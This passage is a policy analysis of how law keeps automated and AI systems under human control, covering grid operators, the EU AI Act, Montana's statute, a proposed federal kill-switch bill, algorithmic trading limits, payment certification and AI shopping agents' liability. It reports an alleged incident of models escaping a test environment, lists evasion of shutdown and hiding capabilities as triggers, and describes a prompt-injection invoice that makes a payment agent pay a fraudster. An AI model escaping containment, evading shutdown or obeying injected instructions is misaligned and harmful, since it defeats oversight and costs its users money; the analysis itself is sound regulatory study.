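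A data centre that suddenly stops drawing 500 MW disturbs the grid's balance as much as a 500 MW power plant that fails, except that the frequency rises instead of falling. The data centre's owner may have good reasons to disconnect, such as protecting the computers from a voltage dip. If software disconnects it automatically, both the grid operator and the data centre's own staff may not find out until afterwards.

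Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* notes that the guideline is voluntary. Operators also have limited power over these customers. The companies that must obey Operating Instructions under *Transmission Operations* include power plant operators and distributors, but not data centres. To reduce a data centre's demand, an operator may have to go through the local utility or rely on a contract.

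NERC is considering rules for data centres, including those that train or run AI. In September 2026, PJM (2026) presented proposed definitions under which a "Computational Load Owner" owns and maintains a data centre and a "Computational Load Operator" runs it. If NERC's standards later covered such companies, the separate definitions would let NERC place a duty to respond on the firm that runs the equipment, even if another firm owns the building.

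### The EU's test for critical infrastructure

NERC's standards mainly govern organisations and control rooms, whereas the EU's AI Act also regulates how software is designed. Annex III of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in managing and operating certain critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee, override and stop it. The utility must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

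Many automatic grid controls would probably fall outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as a relay with a fixed setting or the ACE formula. The oversight rules may therefore not apply to the relay that disconnects a neighbourhood, but the Act is likely to cover a learning program that detects overheating transformers and disconnects them.

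It is less clear whether a learning program that sets the output of power plants counts as a safety component under the Act. The Act's recitals describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but aren't necessary for it to function. A grid needs something to set its plants' output, so on this reading the program might not count, although its failure could do more damage than a faulty temperature alarm. But the Act's general definition includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. The European Commission issued draft guidelines in May 2026, but only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

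An amendment has postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, giving utilities more time to prepare.

A stop function is also harder to design for a grid than for software that sets rents, because rents can stay at yesterday's level. If an operator halts the program that controls generation, power plants can hold their last output, but demand keeps changing. If demand rose by 20 MW a minute on a winter morning, the area would be 200 MW short after ten minutes. The grid stays safe only if another program or a person takes over quickly.

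### Montana's deleted duty to return to human control

The original version of Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), Senate Bill 212, would have applied whenever an AI system controlled all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. It would have required the company using the AI to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". Before a full shutdown, the company would have had to consider any disruption that might follow.

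The first version also required a fallback so that the company could keep operating the facility without the AI. The company had to test its plan and review it every year. Testing might have been the most valuable part, for the same reason that a landlord should rehearse her step-in right. But the word "reasonable" was vague. An hour might be reasonable for a program that schedules maintenance but far too long for one that controls generation.

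The Montana Legislature dropped all of these duties from the version it enacted. The deployer needs only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised AI framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It develops this policy "after deploying the system". The Act sets no deadline for doing so and does not require a fallback, a test or an annual review. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

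The enacted version also covers fewer systems, because it applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. The Act doesn't define a consequential decision. Colorado's 2024 AI law used the phrase for decisions about people, such as decisions on jobs, loans and housing, so a utility might argue that raising a power plant's output isn't one.

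The Montana rule also has exceptions, similar to those in the EU's Act, for systems intended for narrow procedural tasks or for preparatory work before an assessment. A program that prepares options for an operator might therefore be exempt, even if it largely determined the operator's decisions in practice.

The rest of the Act could make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. It allows state and local government to restrict the private use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI and return infrastructure to human control as one such interest. The enacted text instead lists ensuring that a facility has a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a state agency could still argue that a shutdown rule serves a compelling interest, but it couldn't cite the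 list as support.

NERC's standards still apply to the high-voltage grid in Montana, but section 215 excludes local distribution facilities, where projects such as the "agentic grid engine" would operate. Montana's original bill could have required a tested fallback for an AI system on those local networks, if they counted as critical infrastructure. The enacted version might only require a utility to write a policy.

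### A federal off switch

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down, suspend or slow an advanced AI model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed it in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into another company, Hugging Face.

According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), which relies on POLITICO's reading of the text, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and would generally cover models developed with at least $100 million in computing resources. Companies would have to report serious safety incidents and maintain the technical ability to shut their models down. Violations could cost up to $20 million a day.

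The Secretary would consult the director of national intelligence and the commerce secretary before deciding that an emergency justified an order. Possible triggers include a model that tries to hide its capabilities or evade shutdown, an incident that kills at least 10 people, and economic damage of at least $100 million. A major blackout could exceed both the death and damage thresholds within a day. The order would then come too late to prevent those deaths and losses, although it might prevent a second blackout.

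The thresholds would exclude many programs that could run a grid. A small vendor might sell a utility a control program that cost $2 million to train, and neither the vendor nor the program would be large enough to qualify. Montana's original bill instead placed the duty on whoever used AI to control critical infrastructure, regardless of the developer's size.

A federal order could also affect a utility that had done nothing wrong. Suppose a distributor uses a leading company's model to help reroute power around damaged lines, and the Secretary suspends the model because of an incident at a bank. The distributor would lose the model too, perhaps during a storm. Its operators could read the alarms themselves if the model had only been summarising them, but if it had been operating the switches, they would need another way to control the switches and recent practice in using it.

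## Securities trading: limits set before the order and a duty to stop

Trading firms, like grid operators, rely on programs that act too fast for a person to approve each action. US and EU law therefore require firms to check electronic orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange. EU law also requires firms that use trading algorithms to have a stop function that cancels their open orders. That function can't reverse completed trades. A trading firm can stop its programs more freely than a grid operator can, because doing so doesn't cut off anyone's electricity.

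### One order on its way to the exchange

Suppose an investment firm wants to buy 20,000 shares that trade at about €50 each. One order of that size might push the price up, so the firm's algorithm splits it into 40 orders of 500 shares. Traders call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. The first child order is priced at €50.10 a share, or €25,050 in total.

Before the order leaves the firm, another program compares it with limits that people have set. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a set of technical rules known as RTS 6, requires several kinds of limit but lets each firm choose the numbers. The figures below are invented.

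| Control | The firm's limit | A faulty order that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | €48.50 to €51.50, or 3% either side of €50 | 500 shares at €501, after a misplaced decimal point |
| Maximum order size | 2,000 shares | All 20,000 shares in a single order |
| Maximum order value | €100,000 | 500 shares in the wrong company, at €900 each |
| Message limit | 100 messages a second | An order that the algorithm places and cancels 300 times a second |
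| Repeat limit | 60 purchases, then the algorithm shuts off | The 61st purchase |
| Credit or capital limit | €2 million a day | Any order that takes the day's total above €2 million |

The first child order passes every check, but some faults don't show in any single order. If the algorithm fails to record its purchases, it may keep sending the same child order after it has bought all 20,000 shares. The 41st order looks the same as the first, so it also passes the checks on price, size and value.

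To prevent this fault, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tells firms in its guidance, *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. This check would block the 41st child order. Without it, the repeat limit would shut the algorithm off after 60 orders, by which point the firm would have 10,000 shares too many. The algorithm would stay off until a designated member of staff switched it back on. If the repeat limit failed too, the €2 million limit would block the 80th order.

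RTS 6 also requires the trader in charge of the algorithm, and a risk control team that doesn't report to that trader, to monitor trading in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds. At 20 orders a second, the faulty algorithm could send 100 orders in that time, worth about €2.5 million. Monitoring therefore can't replace automatic limits, though a person may notice a problem that no limit covers.

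Someone who notices a problem can use the stop function, which European rules call kill functionality. It must be able to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems doesn't need one button for all of them, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order. The firm would still own the 10,000 extra shares it had already bought. If it sold them for 50 cents less each than it paid, it would lose €5,000.

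A sudden stop can also harm other traders, as it did in *Quoine* when a program stopped placing orders. RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to plan how it will manage the remaining orders and shares.

Orders that pass the firm's checks must then pass the exchange's controls. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires an exchange to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending a firm's access and cancelling orders or completed trades. If the exchange in the example paused trading whenever a share moved by 5% in five minutes, the pause would apply to every firm, including those whose algorithms were working properly.

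### Who may change the limits

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* in 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for its own trading, and must reject orders that look like duplicates or have an abnormal price or size. It must keep these limits and checks under its "direct and exclusive control".

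If a hedge fund with a $10 million limit wants to trade more one afternoon, only its broker may raise the limit. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly, and that nobody else, not even the broker's sister company, may adjust them. As in the separation that Fama and Jensen describe, the fund proposes trades, and the broker, which could lose money if the fund can't pay, decides how large they may become.

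The broker may use a vendor's software for these checks if the vendor is independent of the customer. In Grossman and Hart's terms, the vendor can own the program as long as the broker keeps the right to set the limits. As a narrow exception, the broker may assign legal checks, such as whether a client may trade a particular share, by written contract to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the client better. The broker can't assign the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls.

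The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Neither duty guarantees that anyone at the firm understands the controls. *Market Access*, published by FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, reports that some firms relied on vendors' tools without understanding how they worked, and that some weren't sure what their own limits were. This left vendors with the real authority over limits that the firms formally controlled. The rule also didn't prevent Knight Capital, a broker, from losing hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012 because of a faulty program.

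### What people must do before and after launch

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on securities markets, requires firms to control the risks of algorithmic trading, and RTS 6 sets out the detailed requirements. RTS 6 regulates more of an algorithm's development and use than the American Rule 15c3-5, whose text covers checks on orders but contains no separate duty to test an algorithm or to have a stop function.

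RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm away from the live market, check that it works with the exchange's systems and limit how much it may trade at first. A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch and every substantial update. The firm must also record who made and who approved each material change to the software.

The firm also needs enough staff who understand its algorithms. Compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. At all times, they must either have access to the stop function or be able to reach someone who does. Risk and compliance staff need the authority to challenge traders. Like the duties on grid control rooms, these rules make it more likely that someone with the right to intervene is also informed.

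Once a year, the firm assesses its algorithms, controls and compliance. It also tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. Risk managers write a report on the assessment, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money under the British version of RTS 6. Some of their self-assessments left out whole topics, such as outsourcing and the training of compliance staff.

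### Why nobody has to approve each trade

Neither the American nor the European rules require a person to approve individual trades. A person could not review every order from an algorithm that sends 20 a second, or 72,000 an hour, and a price may be gone before anyone has read it. Approval would also miss some serious faults. Someone checking the repeated child orders one at a time would see 500 shares at a normal price and have no reason to refuse the 41st. A program that keeps a running total would catch the fault more reliably.

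Regulators don't accept a person's approval as a substitute for automatic limits. According to the SEC's staff, a broker may rely on manual checks if it takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand, but it needs automated checks once an electronic system helps to carry out the trade. In the EU, ESMA says that the rules on algorithmic trading apply if an algorithm chose an order's price, quantity or timing, even if a trader authorises every order.

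The definition excludes software that only suggests investments, if no algorithm carries out the trade. If an AI system recommends buying 20,000 shares and a trader enters the order by hand, the order limits in RTS 6 aren't required for that trade. The trader might follow every recommendation, so that the software effectively determines what the firm buys. ESMA still expects the firm to have controls against erroneous orders, but these would catch a mistyped price, not a poor recommendation.

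Under RTS 6, people make their decisions when they approve the algorithm, set its limits, restart it after a shutdown or handle an order that a limit has blocked. A firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and only if its risk managers verify the order and a designated person authorises it.

ESMA calls such a limit a hard block. The firm keeps final authority, but a trader, who may be under pressure to complete the trade, may not override the block on her own authority or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold and let her continue. She should have to take an active step to do so, such as entering the order again. This design makes the risky choice slower, unlike RealPage's alleged screen layout.

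### Outside algorithms and small changes

A trader's error at Citigroup started the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA issued its briefing in February 2026, after a review of firms' order limits that followed the crash. In the briefing, ESMA tells national supervisors how it thinks they should apply the rules, but the briefing doesn't bind firms.

An investment firm that uses an outside company's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with MiFID II and RTS 6. The contract should give the firm access to data, test documents and records, and the firm should help set the order limits. It must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent or help. A trading firm can tell its vendor that supervisors expect this right, while a landlord has to negotiate for it with her software vendor.

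A right to suspend the algorithm is of little use if the firm can't tell when to use it. In the FCA's review, firms with third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how the vendor had developed them. RTS 6 lets a firm use a vendor's testing environment but leaves the firm fully responsible for the testing. If the firm can't afford staff who can judge the results, that responsibility does more to determine who pays for a failure than to prevent one.

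ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, a firm might retrain a model every week, with its typical order growing by 2% each time. If the firm retests only after a change of more than 10% from the previous version, it never retests, even though orders are 2.8 times their original size after a year. If it instead compared each version with the last one it tested, it would retest in the fifth week.

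This comparison works only for behaviour that the firm measures. A firm that measures only order size, for example, could miss that the model has learned to trade at riskier times of day. ESMA lists retraining machine-learning components among the changes after which firms should consider new tests. Its approach is more permissive than the French limit on self-revising algorithms in public decisions, because a trading model may keep changing as long as the firm controls the changes.

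Some firms in the FCA's review went further and required a senior manager to approve every change, however small. That makes it harder for changes to build up unnoticed, but a firm that retrained 25 models every week would need 1,300 approvals a year, and the manager might approve them without reading them. Other firms looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which takes less of a senior manager's time and could catch the same problem.

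### A named person who answers for the algorithm

British law adds personal responsibility through the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve a firm's most senior managers, and the firm must state in writing what each is responsible for. The regulator can penalise a manager personally when the firm breaks a rule in her area, but only if it shows that she didn't take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach.

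A head of trading wouldn't automatically be liable for the algorithm that kept buying shares. She would have a good defence if she had asked how the firm checked running totals, read the test results and corrected the weaknesses they revealed. Her position would be much worse if she had ignored three earlier alerts about duplicate orders. The regime therefore gives her a personal reason to investigate, even when the firm would save money by leaving the algorithm alone. It may also encourage her to collect documents that would protect her in an inquiry, even if they don't help her understand the algorithm.

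In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains that the examples followed a recommendation from Parliament's Treasury Committee and cover tools that a firm buys or that come as part of another system. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) says senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, with expert help where necessary. The FCA also wants human oversight to be meaningful, not a "box-ticking exercise".

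Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who would supervise them, and staff had no clear way to report problems or challenge a decision. Even if such a firm's statement of responsibilities names the right senior manager, a warning may not reach her. The FCA repeated in November that firms and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported.

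### Whether the rules already fit AI

The main argument for keeping the present rules is that order limits work regardless of how a program generates an order. A price collar blocks a bid of €501 whether it came from a line of code or a neural network. ESMA acknowledges that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but it wants supervisors to check how firms deal with AI in their annual self-assessments. It also says firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. The FCA proposes no new rules either. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently class AI trading as high-risk, so the oversight duties in Article 14 don't apply to it. However, RTS 6 already requires monitoring and a stop function.

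The FCA's 2025 review gives this argument some support, since all ten firms had adequate limits on their orders. But the sample was small, and the FCA relied on documents, data and meetings, which can't show how well staff would respond to a failure. Some compliance staff also knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it effectively. They would probably find a model that learns from data even harder to question.

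Order limits also contain the damage from bad trading decisions, even though they do not detect which decisions are bad. According to ESMA, some firms use advanced AI to produce trading signals, and a conventional algorithm then acts on them, often with no human intervention. If a language model misclassified an old bankruptcy report as new, the algorithm might sell the company's shares in orders of normal size and price. Only the limit on total exposure would stop it. ESMA therefore tells firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their limits.

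An algorithm that learns from its profits might also manipulate the market while keeping every order within the limits. For example, it might discover that placing and cancelling small orders moves prices in its favour, which can be illegal. RTS 6 requires automated surveillance for manipulation, but alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day, so an algorithm could manipulate prices for a whole day before anyone received one. In the FCA's review, some firms considered such risks more thoroughly in surveillance after trading than in tests before launch.

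Limits that each firm sets for itself are least effective when many firms' algorithms behave alike. If fifty firms used similar models and each sold €2 million of the same share within a minute, they would sell €100 million in total without any firm exceeding its limit. A firm's annual test doubles its own trading volume but doesn't show what would happen if the other 49 firms sold at the same time. The exchange can pause trading, but usually only after the price has moved.

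Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in October 2026 that AI had magnified the risks of volatility, concentration and market abuse, according to Investment Week's *FCA chief* (2026). This is a warning, not a measurement of how often trading models act alike. The FCA also expects firms to know how much they depend on a single supplier or AI model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A firm can count its own suppliers but can't easily find out which models its competitors use, though a regulator could ask all of them.

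The FCA also plans a framework for AI agents in finance, which will cover their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. RTS 6 already requires a firm to trace every order to an algorithm and to the trader, desk or client responsible for it. Tracing orders is harder when a consumer's own agent invests through accounts at several firms. Each firm could check the agent's orders against the firm's own limits, but none would know the total the consumer had allowed the agent to spend.

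## Payments and public money: who authorises and who pays out

Governments separated approving a bill from paying it long before software could do either. In the US federal government, one official certifies that a payment is correct and lawful, and another sends the money. Consumers who let AI agents shop for them also need a way to show what they authorised, but it is much less clear who bears the loss when an agent spends too much.

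### Two officials for one payment

Suppose a federal agency owes a contractor $48,000 for a new roof. A certifying officer checks the bill and certifies a voucher for payment. Under 31 U.S.C. 3528, she is responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, for the arithmetic, and for the legality of the payment under the appropriation, which is the money Congress has provided for that purpose. If the government pays the wrong amount because her certificate was inaccurate, she may have to repay the loss.

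A disbursing officer, usually at the Treasury, sends the money. Under 31 U.S.C. 3325, the officer may pay only if the head of the agency, or an employee authorised in writing by the head, has certified the voucher. The officer checks that the voucher is in proper form, that the right person has certified it and that the amount is correctly calculated from the certified facts, but doesn't decide whether the agency needed what it is paying for.

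A landlord's property manager loses little by approving a bad invoice, but the certifying officer could lose $48,000. That risk gives her a strong reason to investigate, though it could also make her refuse lawful bills that look unusual. For protection, she can ask the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), for a decision before certifying a doubtful payment. The Comptroller General can also excuse her from repaying if she relied on official records and could not have discovered the error with reasonable diligence.

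No officer can read every voucher in a batch of 50,000, so 31 U.S.C. 3521 allows an agency to check a sample. An officer who follows the sampling procedure in good faith isn't liable for errors in unchecked vouchers, as long as she and the agency try to recover the money. Sampling is better at revealing common errors than rare ones. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, the batch contains 50 errors, and a random sample of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Software can prepare the vouchers and flag suspicious ones, but section 3325 still requires an official to certify them.

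### A committee that votes and a desk that trades

In American monetary policy, a committee sets the target interest rate and a trading desk carries out the market operations to maintain it. The Federal Open Market Committee has twelve voting members, made up of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and five presidents of its regional banks. It normally meets eight times a year and votes on a target range for the federal funds rate, the interest rate at which banks lend to one another overnight. It also votes on a written directive instructing the trading desk at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to carry out the operations needed to keep the rate within that range. The directive sets the terms of some of these operations. Section 12A of the Federal Reserve Act forbids the regional banks to conduct open market operations except as the committee directs.

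The desk can't choose the target, but it has some discretion over how to reach it. On 17 September 2019, the federal funds rate rose to 2.30%, above the target range of 2% to 2.25%. That morning, the desk offered to lend up to $75 billion overnight and lent about $53 billion. It didn't need a separate vote, because the directive already authorised such operations.

At its regular meetings, the committee votes to ratify the desk's transactions since the previous meeting. By then, borrowers have usually repaid the overnight loans, so a refusal would do little to reverse them. The committee controls the desk mainly through its next directive, which could narrow what the desk may do. A program could make many of the desk's trades under the same arrangement, as long as the committee still understood the market well enough to write the directive.

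### Interest rates by formula

Some economists and legislators have wanted to limit the committee's own discretion. In 1993 John Taylor, an American economist, published a formula that roughly described how the Federal Reserve had recently set interest rates:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2

Here i is the federal funds rate, π is inflation over the past year, and y is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% above that level, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2, or 6%.

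The House of Representatives passed two bills that used Taylor's formula, the FORM Act in 2015 and the Financial CHOICE Act in 2017, but neither became law. Both would have required the committee to choose a rule for adjusting interest rates to economic data and send it to Congress. The committee would have had to compare its rule with Taylor's formula and explain any difference. It could have departed from its rule when market conditions changed, if it explained why. The GAO would have checked compliance, and a negative finding could have led to an audit of monetary policy and a hearing in Congress.

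These bills would have let the committee choose the interest rate but made some choices more troublesome than others. Property managers using RealPage's software allegedly faced similar pressure, as they had to give a business reason for each recommended rent they rejected. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, opposed the 2015 bill because she thought it would expose monetary policy to political pressure.

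Milton Friedman proposed a stricter rule, under which the amount of money in the economy would grow by a fixed percentage every year. That would have removed most of the committee's discretion. Congress would still have had final authority, because it could have changed the percentage or repealed the rule.

Even a binding version of Taylor's formula would leave room for judgment, because nobody can directly measure how much output the economy can sustain. In the example above, if economists raised their estimate of sustainable output by 2%, y would fall from 1 to about −1, and the formula would give 5% instead of 6%. Whoever made that estimate would therefore partly decide the interest rate.

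### What a shopper signs

A shopper who gives an AI agent a budget is issuing a directive, and she needs a record of it that other people can check. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues describe several technical standards for such records, including the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google leads. AP2 records the user's instructions and her approval of a purchase in digitally signed "mandates". A digital signature lets others check that a particular key, such as one stored on her phone, signed the text and that nobody has changed it since.

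Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy groceries for up to $200 by Friday. In the version of AP2 that Google published in September 2025, she first signs an intent mandate containing these instructions. The agent passes it to a grocer, whose system replies with a signed cart listing the goods and price. If she is available, she reads the cart and signs it too. If she has told the agent to buy without her, it may accept a cart that meets the intent mandate's conditions. A separate payment mandate then goes to the card network and her bank.

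| Record | What it contains | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | Groceries, up to $200, by Friday | The agent, and the grocer if the shopper is absent |
| Cart mandate | The goods, the final price and the delivery terms | The shopper and the grocer |
| Payment mandate | The payment, the involvement of an AI agent, and whether the shopper was present | The card network and the bank |

If the shopper later disputes the purchase, the parties can compare the three records. The signatures prove what she approved, but not that she understood it. She might also have left something out, such as whether the $200 included delivery. Klungness and colleagues point out that no court or regulator has yet tested this kind of record.

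Card networks have added their own rules. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide to the American rules by the law firm Goodwin, Visa requires companies that provide payment agents to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, apply spending controls that match it and keep records of each transaction. Some networks replace the card number with a token, a substitute code that works only for the agent and on which the user can set limits (Freshfields, *Agentic AI in the payments chain*, 2026). A prepaid wallet is a simpler way to limit spending, because the agent can't spend more than the wallet contains.

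In the United States, a company that controls the movement of other people's money may need a money transmitter's licence in every state where it operates. Klungness and colleagues warn that a platform able to pause or redirect payments is more likely to face this requirement than one that only passes on users' orders. A small company might therefore leave out an override that would protect its users, because including it could subject the company to fifty sets of licensing rules.

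Few people seem to rely on these arrangements so far. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), notes from a June discussion, reports that four major standards appeared within a year. One of them, x402, had reportedly handled more than 150 million transactions, but its volume had since fallen, raising doubts about how much early use reflected genuine demand. OpenAI had also withdrawn its trial of instant checkout.

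### Sixty dollars too much

Suppose the agent buys $260 of groceries instead and pays with a token linked to the shopper's debit card. The token has no limit of its own, so the payment goes through. The shopper asks her bank to return the extra $60.

Regulation E protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this exclusion makes the consumer "fully liable" for transfers by a family member or co-worker who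 exceeds the authority given.

The shopper would probably lose even if she objected that these exclusions concern persons and that a program isn't one. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation, but the basic definition also requires a person other than the consumer to initiate the transfer. If the program is her tool, as American common law generally treats software, she initiated the transfer herself. If the company behind the agent counts as the person, she gave that company the means of access and it exceeded her instructions. The bank could also argue that she benefited from the payment, because she received $260 of groceries.

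Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. Goodwin calls the question between a user and her bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour, provided that the bank followed its security procedures and the user had not withdrawn the agent's authority. Klungness and colleagues consider two questions unresolved: whether giving an agent access to an account satisfies Regulation E, and what happens when the agent acts against the user's instructions. For an ordinary overspend, Goodwin's answer seems stronger, because the user would lose under both readings of "person". The doubts Klungness and colleagues raise matter more when the agent pays someone the user never meant to deal with and the user receives nothing.

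If the shopper tells the bank that the agent may no longer pay from her account, the exclusion shouldn't apply to later purchases. She would still have to avoid benefiting from the purchase, perhaps by refusing the delivery. Switching the agent off in its own app may not be enough, because the commentary requires her to notify the bank.

She could have another argument if she paid by credit card. Under Regulation Z, as Goodwin explains, a payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that overspends. But she may dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If she turns away the extra groceries at the door, she may get her money back, usually at the grocer's expense, but she will find it hard to claim that she never accepted groceries she has eaten.

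The signed mandate could also weaken the grocer's case. In *Kidd*, the record company had to pay singers who didn't know of the limit on its agent's authority, but a grocer that has received the mandate knows the limit is $200.

Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it wouldn't protect the landlord's company. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs business payment orders and wire transfers. According to Goodwin, the bank and its customer may agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the order even if nobody authorised it. The landlord therefore needs to put the limit into that procedure, where the bank has to apply it, before an agent wires $3,000 to the wrong contractor.

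In each of these cases, the user could also claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin expects such disputes to depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A user who sets a clear limit of $200 has a strong claim if the agent exceeds it, but few instructions cover everything. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight exactly as instructed but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Grossman and Hart's incomplete contracts also leave some decisions unspecified, but here a program makes those decisions, often before the user knows that the instructions left them open.

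The supplier's terms of service may try to exclude such claims. A senior enforcement attorney for New York State told bankers in November that these terms might not fully protect the makers of AI agents, as Hill reported in *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (2026). The attorney suggested that consumers could also sue under product liability, the law on defective goods.

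### The same purchase in Britain and the EU

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 treat a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it, which they can do in advance. If they haven't consented, their bank must normally refund them promptly. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, explains that it is difficult to decide what advance consent covers when an AI agent makes the payment.

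Suppose the shopper sets a £200 limit and the same agent spends £260. She could argue that she never consented to a payment above £200. The bank could reply that regulation 67 requires consent in the form that she and the bank agreed, and that she gave that consent when she linked the agent to her card. The bank has the better argument if she told only the agent about the limit, but she has the better argument if the limit was part of the token that the bank approved. A successful claim would probably cover the whole £260, because the regulations require a refund of the unauthorised payment, not just the excess. She would still owe the grocer for any food she kept.

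She may have a second way to get a refund, even if the payment was authorised. Regulation 79 entitles payers to a refund of some payments made through a merchant if the authorisation didn't specify the exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. She has eight weeks to ask for it. A limit of £200 is good evidence that she didn't expect to pay £260. The bank could answer that the agent approved an exact amount at the checkout, so the outcome depends on whether the agent's approval counts as hers.

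Law firms differ on how large the gap is. Freshfields treats an agent exceeding its spending limit as a central unanswered question. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable thought liability was relatively clear for consumers' agents with preset limits, but they also asked what should happen if an agent with a £200 limit found the product for £202. Many shoppers would gladly pay the extra £2. A firm limit would block the purchase, while a request for approval would let the shopper decide without allowing the agent to exceed every limit by 1%.

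Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* suggests that regulators could divide authorisation into two stages. They would first ask whether the user authorised the agent to act and within what limits, such as £100 a month, and then whether each payment stayed within those limits. The £260 purchase would pass the first stage and fail the second, and whoever deployed the agent might have to bear some of the loss. This would separate the shopper's decision to delegate from the agent's mistake, whereas the American rule on exceeded authority treats them together.

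EU law is similar because the British regulations implemented an EU directive before Britain left. The EU has since agreed a new directive and a directly applicable regulation on payments, while the British government plans to move many of its detailed requirements into the FCA's rulebook. BCLP's *UK Payment Services Regulation* (2026) describes this as the beginning of a divergence. In a few years, the same £260 purchase could be treated differently in London and Dublin.

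Both systems also require strong customer authentication, which means at least two independent proofs from what a person knows, has or is, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, so Freshfields suggests giving it a token, limited in time and scope, showing that the user has already proved her identity. The British government has decided to revoke the current authentication requirements and let the FCA write more flexible ones, according to Mondaq's *Modernising UK Payments* (2026).

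### When somebody deceives the agent

A fraudster can exploit the authority that someone has validly given an automated agent to make payments. RUSI describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. An invoice arrives with hidden instructions to use new bank details, a technique called prompt injection, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner hasn't clicked on anything or seen the payment.

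To get a refund, the owner could argue that the payment was unauthorised, but she gave the agent permission to pay invoices. She could instead rely on Britain's scheme for authorised push payment fraud, in which fraudsters trick people into sending them money. The scheme covers very small businesses, and banks must reimburse most victims. Freshfields reports that the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, up to £85,000. But the scheme covers dishonesty that manipulates or persuades "a consumer", and here the fraudster manipulated a program.

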